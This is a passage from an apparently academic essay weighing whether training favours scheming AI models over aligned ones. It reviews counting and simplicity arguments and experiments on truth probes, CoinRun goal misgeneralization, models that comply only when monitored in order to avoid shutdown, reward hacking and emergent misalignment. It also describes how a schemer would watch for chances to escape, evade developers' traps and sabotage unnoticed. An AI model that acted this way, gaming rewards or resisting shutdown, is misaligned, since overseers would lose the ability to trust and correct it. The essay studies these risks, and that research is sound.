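This doesn't show that schemers are as unlikely as networks that overfit, because the main reason networks avoid overfitting doesn't apply to schemers. A function that answers at random has a probability of about 2^(−14,170) of getting all 992 additions right. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, a random program is far more likely to be that one than to get the answers right by luck. A program that doesn't add has to store the answers, which take about 14,170 bits. A schemer doesn't have to store any answers, because it uses the same world model and planner as an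 aligned model to work out what gets rewarded in training.

### Counting parameter settings

In the discussion after the essay, Hubinger replied that he had never meant to count functions. He gave the example of points along a straight line, where only one function continues the line and countless others pass through the points and then do something else. The line is still favored if one counts programs, because a short program leaves more bits free to vary, as in Bushnaq's argument. Hubinger would like to count the parameter settings of real networks in the same way, but he thinks researchers don't understand them well enough, so for now he reasons with priors such as program length or circuit size.

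By this way of counting, the counting argument and the simplicity argument are nearly the same. A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay illustrates this with a program that contains the words "the goal is" and then reads whatever is next in memory. Because the program leaves the goal unspecified, it is short and has many versions, each with a different goal.

In his talk, Hubinger said there was essentially only one model of the Jesus kind. That is wrong if you count parameter settings, because swapping hidden neurons produces an enormous number of copies that compute the same function. But if schemers have the same architecture, these swaps multiply both counts by about the same factor, so the ratio hardly changes.

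Belrose answered that it is an empirical question whether more parameter settings produce schemers than aligned models, and that nobody had counted them. She is right, and the volume measurements don't answer the question either. Randomly drawn parameters don't produce models with goals, and existing volume estimates are too imprecise to compare a trained schemer with a trained aligned model.

Carlsmith's response to the essay used the example of Bob, who eats out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know Bob's tastes, we can reasonably guess that he went to a Chinese restaurant. Suppose we then learn that Bob recently played golf in a city that has many more cinemas than golf courses. This shows that Bob doesn't choose his leisure activities at random, but we still know little about what he likes to eat. Similarly, we can infer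 little about which goals SGD favours from its success at avoiding overfitting.

Carlsmith would be more impressed by a specific property that SGD is known to favour and that schemers lack. Consistent behaviour wouldn't qualify, since a schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards. Simplicity might, but Hubinger believes it favours schemers.

Belrose and Pope suggest two other properties. One is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to learn. This matters less for models that write out their reasoning, because each written step extends the chain. The other is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Many small networks have this bias, but any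 capable language model has to overcome it, because adding the word "not" to an instruction should drastically change an aligned model's behaviour too.

They also doubt that a model would store its goal separately. In their view, a goal is a convenient summary of a system's behaviour, and training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. A planner that could serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current one. If they are right, a model's description length doesn't divide neatly into world model, planner and goal, and a schemer might differ from an aligned model throughout the network.

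Carlsmith replied that people seem to represent some of their goals explicitly. Someone who books a flight to New York knows they want to be in New York and that the flight will get them there. A model that plans as well as a person might also represent its goals explicitly. The estimates that follow assume it does, so they apply to the kind of model for which the simplicity argument is strongest.

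### What it costs to specify a goal

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. He considers a model with a trillion parameters that knows at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. If these concepts take up at most 1% of its parameters, each takes up at most a million on average. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save at most about a millionth of the model's parameters.

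Even this is probably too much, because the schemer also has to understand honesty to act honest convincingly. Both models have the concept in their world models, so the aligned model only has to point to it. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but it isn't clear that someone who understands both concepts would find wabi-sabi any harder to pursue.

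Pointers might still differ in length. Carlsmith imagines that the model keeps its concepts in a numbered list. If the developers' goal is number 12,634, its position takes about 14 bits to write down, while any of the first hundred positions takes at most 7. A schemer's goal could be any of the first hundred, which would save 7 bits or more. To set an upper limit, he supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. Each can be labelled with at most 50 bits. If the developers' goal has a label of about average length, even a schemer whose pointer took no bits would save only 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters.

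The 50 bits also limit how much schemers could gain from their numbers. Suppose each goal's prior probability is 2^(−L), where L is the length of its label in bits. The developers' goal then has a prior of 2^(−50), and the schemers' goals have a combined prior of at most 1, so the prior favours schemers by at most 2^50 to one, however the labels are arranged. If every label has 50 bits, no goal is simpler than any other, and the schemers' whole advantage comes from their numbers. If one schemer's goal has an extremely short label, the advantage comes from simplicity. Adding an advantage from simplicity to one from numbers would therefore count the same thing twice.

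The limit on the advantage is lower if several goals would satisfy the developers. With 1,024 acceptable goals, each with a 50-bit label, it falls by 10 bits, from 50 to 40.

### From a share of capacity to odds

Carlsmith concludes that the schemer's savings are very small, and they are small as a share of the model's capacity. But the prior odds depend on the absolute number of bits saved, so a 50-bit saving favors the schemer by about 10^15 to one whether the model has a thousand parameters or a trillion. Under exact posterior sampling, only a better fit could offset those odds, and the aligned model's total training loss would have to be about 35 nats lower than the schemer's.

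| Bits saved by the schemer | Share of a trillion parameters, at one per bit | Prior odds in favour of the schemer | Extra loss per example that would cancel them, over a million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 140 billion | 128 to 1 | 0.000005 nats |
| 50 | 1 in 20 billion | 10^15 to 1 | 0.000035 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 10^301,000 to 1 | 0.69 nats |

Counting one bit per parameter may also give too low an estimate for the prior. If a pointer needs 50 parameters and each has to take one particular value out of 256, this reduces the volume by up to 400 bits.

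Whether the savings matter depends on why training would favour simplicity, and Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons. Simplicity may free parameters that help a model earn reward. Fifty extra parameters would hardly improve a model with a trillion, so he is right to ignore the savings if this is the reason. But training may also favour simplicity regardless of reward, as the volume hypothesis implies. All 50 bits would then count, even if the saved parameters do nothing useful.

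The conclusion therefore depends on how closely SGD follows the posterior. In the main experiment with handwritten digits, the two typically differed by no more than about 3 bits for common functions. If SGD followed the posterior as closely when training a model with goals, at least 46 of the 50 bits favouring schemers would remain. If only a tenth of the 50 bits remained, schemers would be favoured by 5 bits, or 32 to one. If a hundredth remained, the odds would be about 1.4 to one, and almost any other feature of training could outweigh them.

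The match is probably looser than in the digit experiment, because reinforcement learning usually starts from a pretrained network instead of fresh random parameters. Also, the 50 bits are the length of a label in an imaginary list, and making a label one bit longer may not halve the volume.

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for deviating from the pretrained model's behaviour. Belrose and Pope note that this training is a form of Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as evidence. But the inference is about which actions to take. A schemer and an aligned model that take the same actions throughout training receive the same reward and penalty, so this prior can't distinguish them.

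Hubinger ends his talk by describing alignment as some number of bits underwater, meaning how much selection developers would have to add to get an aligned model. He thinks 10 bits might be manageable, perhaps by combining several models, while 10,000 might require fundamentally different training. Carlsmith's upper limit of 50 bits is much closer to the manageable end, even though the odds sound overwhelming. Developers can supply 50 bits with any test that aligned models usually pass and schemers have less than a one in 10^15 chance of passing, but it is hard to find one that a schemer doesn't recognise.

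### The schemer's extra reasoning

A schemer also has to do work that an aligned model doesn't. Carlsmith lists three kinds. The schemer has to figure out that good behaviour in training serves its goal. It has to keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over, even though the developers may set traps. And if it wants to sabotage anything before then, it has to avoid getting caught.

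Carlsmith thinks the first step could be easy, but he compares the checking to planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police control much of what people learn and constantly tempt them to break the law. If a schemer puts too much effort into checking, it does its assigned task worse and SGD will penalise it, but if it puts in too little, it may reveal itself or miss its chance. Sabotage has further drawbacks, but a schemer can do without it.

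Carlsmith compares the extra computation a schemer needs with the parameters it saves by having a simpler goal. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs at most 10,000 consecutive steps for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, and the model can't start on its task until it has finished them, the schemer loses about 0.1% of its computation. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters. He thinks the loss of computation probably matters more.

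Percentages of different resources aren't directly comparable, so we compare their effects on the loss. Suppose losing those ten steps raises the schemer's loss by 0.00001 nats per example. Over a million examples, this adds up to 10 nats and reduces the schemer's advantage from 35 nats to about 25, which still favors it by about 50 billion to one. The two models are even at about 3.5 million examples. At ten million, the schemer has lost 100 nats and the aligned model is ahead by 65. With enough data, an exact Bayesian learner would therefore reject the schemer.

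But a schemer's extra reasoning might not reduce its training performance at all. The network may be able to do this reasoning in parallel with other work, or have layers to spare on most inputs. It might also store the conclusion that it should behave as training rewards, instead of deriving it each time. In any of these cases, the prior would determine whether an exact Bayesian learner favors the schemer or the aligned model. The outcome for such a learner therefore depends almost entirely on whether the extra reasoning reduces performance at all.

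Carlsmith suspects that both effects could be negligible under SGD compared with larger influences, such as how much room the model gets to write out its reasoning or when developers stop training. He calls this slack, and it weakens the speed argument against schemers as much as the simplicity argument for them.

The schemer's extra reasoning may take parameters as well as time. Hubinger thinks it needs hardly any extra parameters, because the schemer works out what the developers want while it is running and uses a planner that it needs anyway, but Carlsmith is less sure. If recognising a real chance to escape takes even fifty bits beyond ordinary planning, about six characters of ordinary computer text, the schemer loses its whole advantage. Nobody knows whether it does, and an error of a few dozen bits in describing a planner that might take billions of bits is enough to reverse the comparison.

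Carlsmith also considers whether a schemer might do its task less well because it doesn't care about the task itself. He imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because they love stacking bricks and the other to earn money for making paperclips. The first would probably develop better habits and a better feel for the work. Carlsmith calls this argument speculative and gives it little weight.

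Developers could try to discourage the extra reasoning by penalising computation. Hubinger doubts this would be practical, because bigger models perform better. He cites a translation experiment in which models only just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data. That result concerns a model's size more than the time it spends on each question, so it is weak evidence about a penalty on time. Hubinger suggests a penalty on the average length of written reasoning might help. It would discourage scheming on easy questions, where the extra steps are a waste, but perhaps not on hard ones that require long reasoning anyway.

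### Would a schemer want the simplest thing possible?

The simplicity argument also has a strange implication for schemers' goals. If SGD strongly favours simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter, it should produce schemers with the simplest long-term goal available, even if that goal has nothing to do with their training. Carlsmith's example is a model that learns to collect gold coins and ends up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. Most stories about scheming instead involve a goal related to the training task, such as collecting gold things for all time.

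Carlsmith is sceptical of the hydrogen prediction. One could avoid it by assuming that concepts which matter in training become easier to turn into goals, but that would also apply to the developers' goal, which matters more in training than almost anything else. If that goal's label shrank from 50 bits to 10, schemers could be favoured by at most 1,024 to one.

The prediction depends on where the schemers' advantage comes from. If all the labels are equally long and schemers are favored because there are more of them, training should produce a different arbitrary goal each time, and hydrogen would be no more likely than any other goal. That is hardly more plausible, since most of those goals would also be unrelated to the training task.

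Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken the motive for scheming. In the standard story, a model plays along in training so that SGD won't change its goal. If SGD keeps replacing goals with simpler ones anyway, playing along won't protect the model's current goal. When Carlsmith raised this problem, Hubinger suggested that a model might still play along because the inductive biases could turn out to favour it. Carlsmith answers that a model able to tell that its goal isn't the simplest would know that the biases don't favour it. So a schemer needs either to have the simplest goal already, which returns to the earlier point about hydrogen, or to be in a training process that leaves its goal alone, in which case final description lengths don't determine its goal.

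### Goals that form early

In the same talk, Hubinger gives a separate argument for the case where the path through training matters. Early in training, a model learns rough goals that usually lead to reward, such as moving right in a video game where the coin is always on the right. Its knowledge of the world also improves, and eventually includes the training process and more about what the developers want than its rough goals reflect. SGD can then improve the model's performance by making it use that knowledge.

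One way is to replace the rough goals with a pointer to what the developers want. Hubinger compares such a model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is often its mother but sometimes a person. SGD has to correct the pointer repeatedly until it works in every case. The other way is to keep the rough goals and make them long-term. The model then plans to play along for now, and its performance immediately becomes as good as its understanding allows. Hubinger thinks this takes fewer changes. After that, all long-term goals lead to the same behaviour in training, so only regularisation would still alter them.

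This story avoids the hydrogen problem, because the schemer keeps a version of what it learned early. But it assumes that SGD can lengthen a goal's time horizon in steps that each improve performance. A model that cares slightly more about the future, but hasn't yet worked out that doing well in training would serve its goal, may give up reward now for something later and so perform worse. SGD has trouble finding even a short program if no part of it helps until the rest is in place, as with parity.

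Training could produce an aligned model if the model's goals came to match the developers' before it understood that it was in training. Scheming would then offer no further improvement, so SGD would not favor it. Hubinger considers this unlikely for complicated goals, because each refinement of the goal brings a smaller benefit and SGD would improve the model's knowledge of the world in the meantime. He finds it more plausible for a simple goal such as predicting text, and guesses that pretraining alone won't produce schemers.

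The usual order of training for language models can support arguments for either aligned models or schemers. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton expects developers to keep pretraining models on large amounts of data and then training them to follow directions within ethical limits. A model can learn a great deal about machine learning during pretraining, before it has the right goals, which is the order that worries Hubinger. But it can also learn what people mean by honesty and helpfulness before it has any long-term goals, in which case a pointer to the developers' wishes may need little correction.

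If early goals last, timing can outweigh any difference in final volume. Suppose schemers have the full 50-bit advantage in volume, but 90% of training runs settle on the developers' goal before scheming becomes possible. Even if all the other runs produce schemers, aligned models outnumber them nine to one. The route through training has then shifted the odds by about 53 bits towards aligned models. Timing can also favour schemers when aligned models have more volume, if most models settle on a long-term goal of their own first.

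It is uncertain how long an early goal lasts. As evidence that early training can have lasting effects, Hubinger cites experiments in which copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalised very differently, although a perfect posterior sampler would also produce some variation. As evidence against lasting effects, he cites grokking, where networks end up with the same solution whatever they learned first. If goals also keep changing late in training, a long stage of reinforcement learning would give the final volumes more influence than a short stage would.

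## Training experiments in which both solutions fit the data

Researchers can also set up these choices directly by training a model on examples that two solutions fit equally well, then testing it on inputs where the solutions disagree, as Wang and Murfet did with brackets. Several teams have run similar experiments on probes that read a model's internal state, game-playing agents, and language models that can detect when someone is monitoring them. Such an experiment reveals an inductive bias only if the fit is equal, since a tiny difference in loss can outweigh a large prior advantage.

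### Probes that could track the truth or the model's output

A probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, is a simple kind of reporter. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained probes on labels that matched both the truth and the language model's own output. They first fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, for example, the mistake was to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. They produced 96 of these quirky models by fine-tuning eight models of up to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 sets of questions.

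They then trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer, on prompts that contained Alice's name. Alice's answers are correct, so a probe could fit them by tracking either the truth or what the model was about to output, which differ when the prompt contains Bob's name.

The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then calculated

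share of gap recovered = (probe's score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained and tested on Alice's correct labels. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the team trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method then recovered 75% of the gap, scoring about 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

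Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, while results in later layers, closer to the output, were less predictable. This fits the earlier argument that the choice of reporter depends on how the predictor stores each answer. Developers could choose a layer without looking at any of Bob's questions, as Mallen and colleagues did by taking the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as at the best layer.

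They also ran a test that resembles Guess and Check. They drew 10 million random probes, reversed any that did worse than chance on Alice's easy questions, and tested them all on Bob's hard ones. Probes that tracked the truth reasonably well and probes that tracked the output reasonably well were both fairly common. But doing better than chance is a much weaker requirement than fitting the labels, so the test doesn't measure the relative volume of the two kinds of reporter.

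The result is encouraging for direct translators, but Bob's mistakes follow a simple rule that the researchers added by fine-tuning, whereas a human simulator would have to track what a person would believe. The same fine-tuning also taught the models the correct answers in Alice's prompts, which may have made the truth easier to find.

### Truth, wording and common belief

A probe trained on true and false statements might also fit its labels by detecting which things are associated, such as a city and its country. Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth but keeps the association. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, therefore trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did no better than chance on any topic with Llama-2-7B, an older and weaker model, but they beat chance on four topics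 with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Different types of probe gave similar results on the more capable models, so Bao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models rather than the probes.

Probes trained on statements about animals scored 1.0 on held-out statements with the original weights of Llama-3.1-8B, but between 0.50 and 0.58 when the team replaced those weights with random ones. A probe's own bias toward simple rules can therefore only select among the features that pretraining has made available.

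A probe can do better than chance and still miss many errors. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions, and a probe trained on simple statements classified each answer as true or false. Overall, 55% of the sampled answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. These figures imply that about four in five of the rejected answers were wrong, but that the probe also accepted nearly two-thirds of all the wrong answers.

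Wording is another possible shortcut. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reanalysed an influential 2023 study of truth probes by training a classifier only on short sequences of letters and words from the text. On two datasets that compare numbers, this classifier was 97% to 99% accurate, so a probe's high score there shows little about the model. But when trained on those datasets and tested on statements about Spanish translations, the classifier was right only 49% of the time, while the published probes had reached 97%. Wording and truth both fitted the training labels almost perfectly, and the probes had learned something that still worked when the wording no longer helped.

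None of these tests separates truth from common belief. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may capture the overlap between the two, since language models learn mostly by imitating text that people wrote. A direct translator and a human simulator would both name the correct country for a city. To tell them apart, researchers need cases in which the model internally represents a fact that people get wrong, like the perfect-looking fake in the SmartVault.

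### Rewarding honesty and agreement equally

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to train a model to answer honestly using a grader that also rewards flattery. The model sees a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and must judge whether the answer is correct. If the user is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for pointing this out and a reward of s for agreeing. s varies between 0.5 and 1.5 across examples, depending on how easily the grader is swayed.

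If the values of s are evenly spread and the model has no information about the grader, always agreeing earns an average reward of 1, the same as always being honest. Training without this information barely changed how often the model accepted wrong sums, which was 47.4% before training and 47.9% after.

Harris and colleagues then broke the tie by adding a label to each example that described how easily the grader was swayed. The best policy is now to be honest when s is below 1 and agree when it is above 1, which earns an average of 1.125 on wrong sums. After training, they gave the model a label it had never seen, for a grader that can't be swayed at all. It accepted an average of 21.6% of wrong sums across nine runs. In six runs the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it kept agreeing with users.

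This approach trains the model to predict what a described evaluator would reward, then gives it a description of an ideal evaluator. It would make a human simulator useful if the model could work out what someone who is never fooled would conclude. The arithmetic experiment tests this only weakly, since graders with s below 1 already rewarded honesty in training. In a second, harder test, the team fine-tuned a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the articles had no labels. But the model had scored 82.0% before fine-tuning, so the labels may mostly have preserved a behaviour it already had.

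### Agents that go to the wrong place

The standard example of two goals that fit the training data equally well is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level, avoids enemies and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

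The agents often picked up the coin anyway, because it lay in their path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin.

The tie between the two solutions was easy to break by varying where the coin appeared in training. In the 2021 study, placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed most of the problem. In a set of 100,000 levels, that is about 2,000 in which an agent that always runs to the end may miss its reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

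That second result is more informative about inductive bias, because more than one rule still fit the training data. An agent could have earned full reward in training by looking for the coin in the rightmost fifth and ignoring it everywhere else, but the agents learned the more general rule. We would not expect this from a counting argument that treats all rules as equally likely. The same bias toward simpler rules may have produced both results, since running right is a simpler rule than finding a coin, and finding a coin is simpler than finding it only in certain places.

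*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* measured the LLC in a similar game, where a mouse looks for cheese on a grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and could otherwise be anywhere. Over 25 training runs, the LLC estimate averaged 126 for policies that head for the corner and eat any cheese on the way, and 329 for policies that go straight to the cheese. The simpler corner policy appeared first, and most runs later moved to the better one.

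Seeking the cheese earned more reward than going to the corner. Under the free energy formula, a difference of 203 in the coefficient amounts to about 2,800 nats over a million episodes, so the Bayesian learner prefers the corner unless cheese-seeking earns at least 0.0028 more reward per episode. For comparison, reaching the cheese immediately earns 1. This calculation ignores the formula's remainder term, and the coefficient estimates varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 47 and 85.

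Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about the same pattern on a larger scale. In their example, even if a specification thousands of pages long determined a single best behaviour, training could settle on a simpler, less aligned shortcut that performs almost as well.

### A model that complies only when monitored

CoinRun agents don't scheme, since they don't represent the fact that they are in training. *Training Natural Schemers*, by Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), reports the experiment that comes closest so far to a choice between an aligned model and a schemer. The team fine-tuned Kimi K2.6, an open-weight language model, to have a long-term goal of helping as many people as possible and to treat rules as a means to that end. They also taught it how oversight works, but never showed it an example of behaving differently when monitored.

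They then used reinforcement learning to make it follow company policies that conflict with users' interests. One policy tells a sales agent to push an expensive plan on customers who only need the free one. They monitored every training episode, and the model could find this out. A model that always complied would therefore earn the same reward as one that complied only when monitored.

The researchers measured the gap between the model's compliance rates with and without monitoring. The control in the table below is a copy of Kimi K2.6 that had learned about oversight but not the long-term goal.

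| Policy | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap afterwards | Control's gap before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the expensive plan | 10 points | 95 points | 35 points |
| Withhold answers on sensitive topics | 18 points | 43 points | 0 points |
| Skip code checks for free users | 1 point | 61 points | 2 points |

After the same reinforcement learning, the control showed no such gap for two of the three policies. It showed some gap for the third, but its written reasoning was about following the policy, not about oversight. So the same reward led to different solutions depending on the starting model.

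The gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance can grow even though the reward never favours scheming. Suppose a model complies in 10 of 100 monitored episodes, seven times in order to stay deployed and three times out of respect for the rule. If training reinforces all ten equally until the model always complies, the proportions stay the same, so the first motive now accounts for 70 episodes and the second for 30. Without monitoring, the model would comply in only those 30, so the gap has grown from 7 percentage points to 70.

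The motives before training roughly fit this account. When the model with the long-term goal complied with the sales policy, an automated classifier attributed 71% of cases to benign scheming (avoiding shutdown to keep helping people). For the control, it attributed 75% of cases to following the policy. But the sales gap ended at 95 points, which is more than proportional growth would produce, so reinforcement learning seems to have also amplified the more common motive.

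The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a schemer. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose traits that should lead to this behaviour and worded each task partly to bring out scheming motives. The control also received much less fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning lasted only 20 steps, and in some runs the gap peaked early and then shrank, so longer training might have removed it. The effect appeared fully in one other model and partly in another, but not in the Nemotron models. It also didn't carry over to a separate test in which a model could misreport a recommendation to replace it, and reinforcement learning slightly reduced such misreporting.

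### From narrow misbehaviour to broad misalignment

Reward hacking means getting reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to do this on coding tasks also became misaligned in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. For comparison, they trained the same models in the same way but with the scoring flaws removed.

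Most of the models learned to hack, but the effect on their other behaviour was inconsistent. In one set of runs, the models that hacked gave misaligned responses about 6% to 13% of the time, averaged over several evaluations. Most of the increase came from one evaluation, which tests whether a model will frame a colleague and had rates of up to 65%. The increase was clear for a model with 32 billion parameters but less clear for a smaller one, because the version trained without the flaws also drifted towards misalignment. In another set of runs, the largest model became significantly less misaligned than its comparison model.

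Hacking fit the training data better than honest programming here. The team chose problems that a strong model solved only about 5% of the time, so hacking earned far more reward. A model that cheats only on coding tests and one that behaves badly in general would fit the data equally well. The results show that training sometimes produces the second kind, but we can't tell from them what it would produce if honest work earned as much reward as cheating.

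Other researchers have studied a similar case without reinforcement learning. Models fine-tuned on harmful advice in one field often become misaligned in others too, although the training data don't require it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that the general solution is measurably more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. An earlier update on the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes models that did learn the narrow solution, giving bad medical advice but otherwise behaving normally. To get them, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects.

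This is some of the best evidence that an inductive bias in large language models can favour a badly behaved solution over a less harmful one. The same bias may well have made CoinRun agents collect coins everywhere, since in both cases the model learned a general rule when a restricted one would have been enough.

The route through training seems to have mattered little in one such case. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate changed during training. They looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but stayed substantially better aligned in general. The apparent differences shrank as they tested the models on more questions, and they found no strong example. But all the runs started from the same model, so the experiment didn't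 test the effect of a different starting point.

A model's state before fine-tuning partly predicted the results. Across questions, a fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with those of the model before any instruction training, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Internal activity on each question before the harmful fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards.

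### How reward-seeking could spread

The blog post *Physics of RL* offers a toy model of when reinforcement learning should produce reward-seeking, which it defines as habitually reasoning about how to get reward and acting on that reasoning. The alternative is a collection of local skills that earn reward in particular tasks without any thought about reward. In the toy model, both solutions can eventually achieve a perfect score and so fit the data, and the result depends on which one scores better earlier in training.

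The post starts from replicator dynamics, equations that biologists use to describe how fitter variants spread through a population. In their simplest form, with k as the learning speed,

change in log-odds of reward-seeking per unit of time = k × (reward with it − reward without it)

Suppose a model starts with reward-seeking in one episode in a thousand, so the log-odds are −6.9, and reward-seeking earns 0.1 more reward than local skills. If k is 1 and this advantage lasts for 100 units of time, the log-odds rise by 10, and the odds end at about 22 to one in favour of reward-seeking. If local skills catch up after 50 units, the log-odds rise by only 5, and reward-seeking ends at about 13% of episodes. The odds stop changing once the two earn the same reward, so the final odds depend on the starting model and on a temporary difference in fit.

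More varied training favours reward-seeking in this model if what the AI learns about getting reward in one task helps it in many others, while each local skill helps in only a few. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, enough variety can make it dominant. In CoinRun, by contrast, more variety led agents to the intended goal. The two results are compatible because varied training removes rules that work only in some situations, and both the intended goal and the goal of getting reward may remain.

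The post warns against taking the details of its toy model seriously. The model assumes that reward-seeking starts with an advantage and that getting better at a task in one way doesn't help with the other. One reader pointed out that reward-seeking might depend on the local skills, in which case training would create little pressure to add it. Reward-seeking also differs from scheming, since a reward-seeker could behave well outside training if it kept trying to do what a good grader would want.

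*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) gives evidence that this kind of reasoning grows during training. In it, OpenAI examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced its o3 model, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. Reasoning about graders and oversight also became more common, even in a test where the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. In one test that OpenAI examined closely, misaligned actions were about as frequent at the end as at the start, but in some others they became more common. So reinforcement learning can encourage this ingredient of scheming even when misaligned actions don't become more frequent.

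### What pretraining and reinforcement learning change

In supervised learning, the training examples are the same whatever the network does. In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions determine which situations it meets and what it gets rewarded for. If the starting model shows some behaviour only once in 10^15 episodes, the chance of seeing it in a million episodes is about one in a billion. Training therefore has almost no chance of rewarding that behaviour unless smaller changes first make it more common, however simple the behaviour is or however much volume it occupies in parameter space. An aligned model and a schemer that act identically in training get the same data, but how the model came to act that way can still affect which of them it becomes.

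*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* handles the changing data by reweighting each episode. An episode that has probability 0.5 under a candidate policy and 0.001 under the policy that produced it counts 500 times. In theory, this lets a Bayesian learner evaluate policies it has never followed. But a few rare episodes can dominate the estimate, and the method fails if the candidate could produce episodes that the policy that produced the data never could. The paper leaves open how closely SGD follows this idealised learner.

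Pretraining changes the prior. The volume measurements assume random initial parameters, but a developer who starts reinforcement learning from a pretrained model needs to know how much of the region around that model leads to each solution. The experiment with natural schemers suggests that the starting model can matter more than any general preference for simple functions, since models fine-tuned differently beforehand reached different solutions under the same reward. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues for the related point that the biases of both pretraining and safety fine-tuning matter for judging how likely deceptive alignment is.

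The evidence that SGD follows volume also comes mostly from small networks. Scherlis and Belrose estimated volume for Pythia 31M, a language model about a thousandth the size of the one Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned. Nobody has tested whether large language models reach different solutions in proportion to their volume, let alone under reinforcement learning.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the volume or the LLC of an aligned model and a deceptive one that perform equally well in training. The closest LLC measurements are those of the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking mice, but neither policy is deceptive and the two earn different rewards. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) is closer in subject, comparing how far researchers can move a model's parameters in the directions given by fine-tuning on insecure and secure code before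 the model fails a safety test. The safe region is much narrower in the insecure direction, though the model's general abilities survive movement in that direction. The paper measures distances along single lines, whereas a volume depends on the distances in all of a language model's billions of directions.

The models from *Training Natural Schemers* would be a good place to start. Some comply all the time and others mainly when monitored, and the reward they were trained on doesn't distinguish the two. Researchers could estimate how much of the parameter space around each model preserves its behaviour, first on monitored episodes alone and then on monitored and unmonitored episodes together. They would also need to measure every model from the same pretrained starting point, because the models were fine-tuned differently before reinforcement learning.
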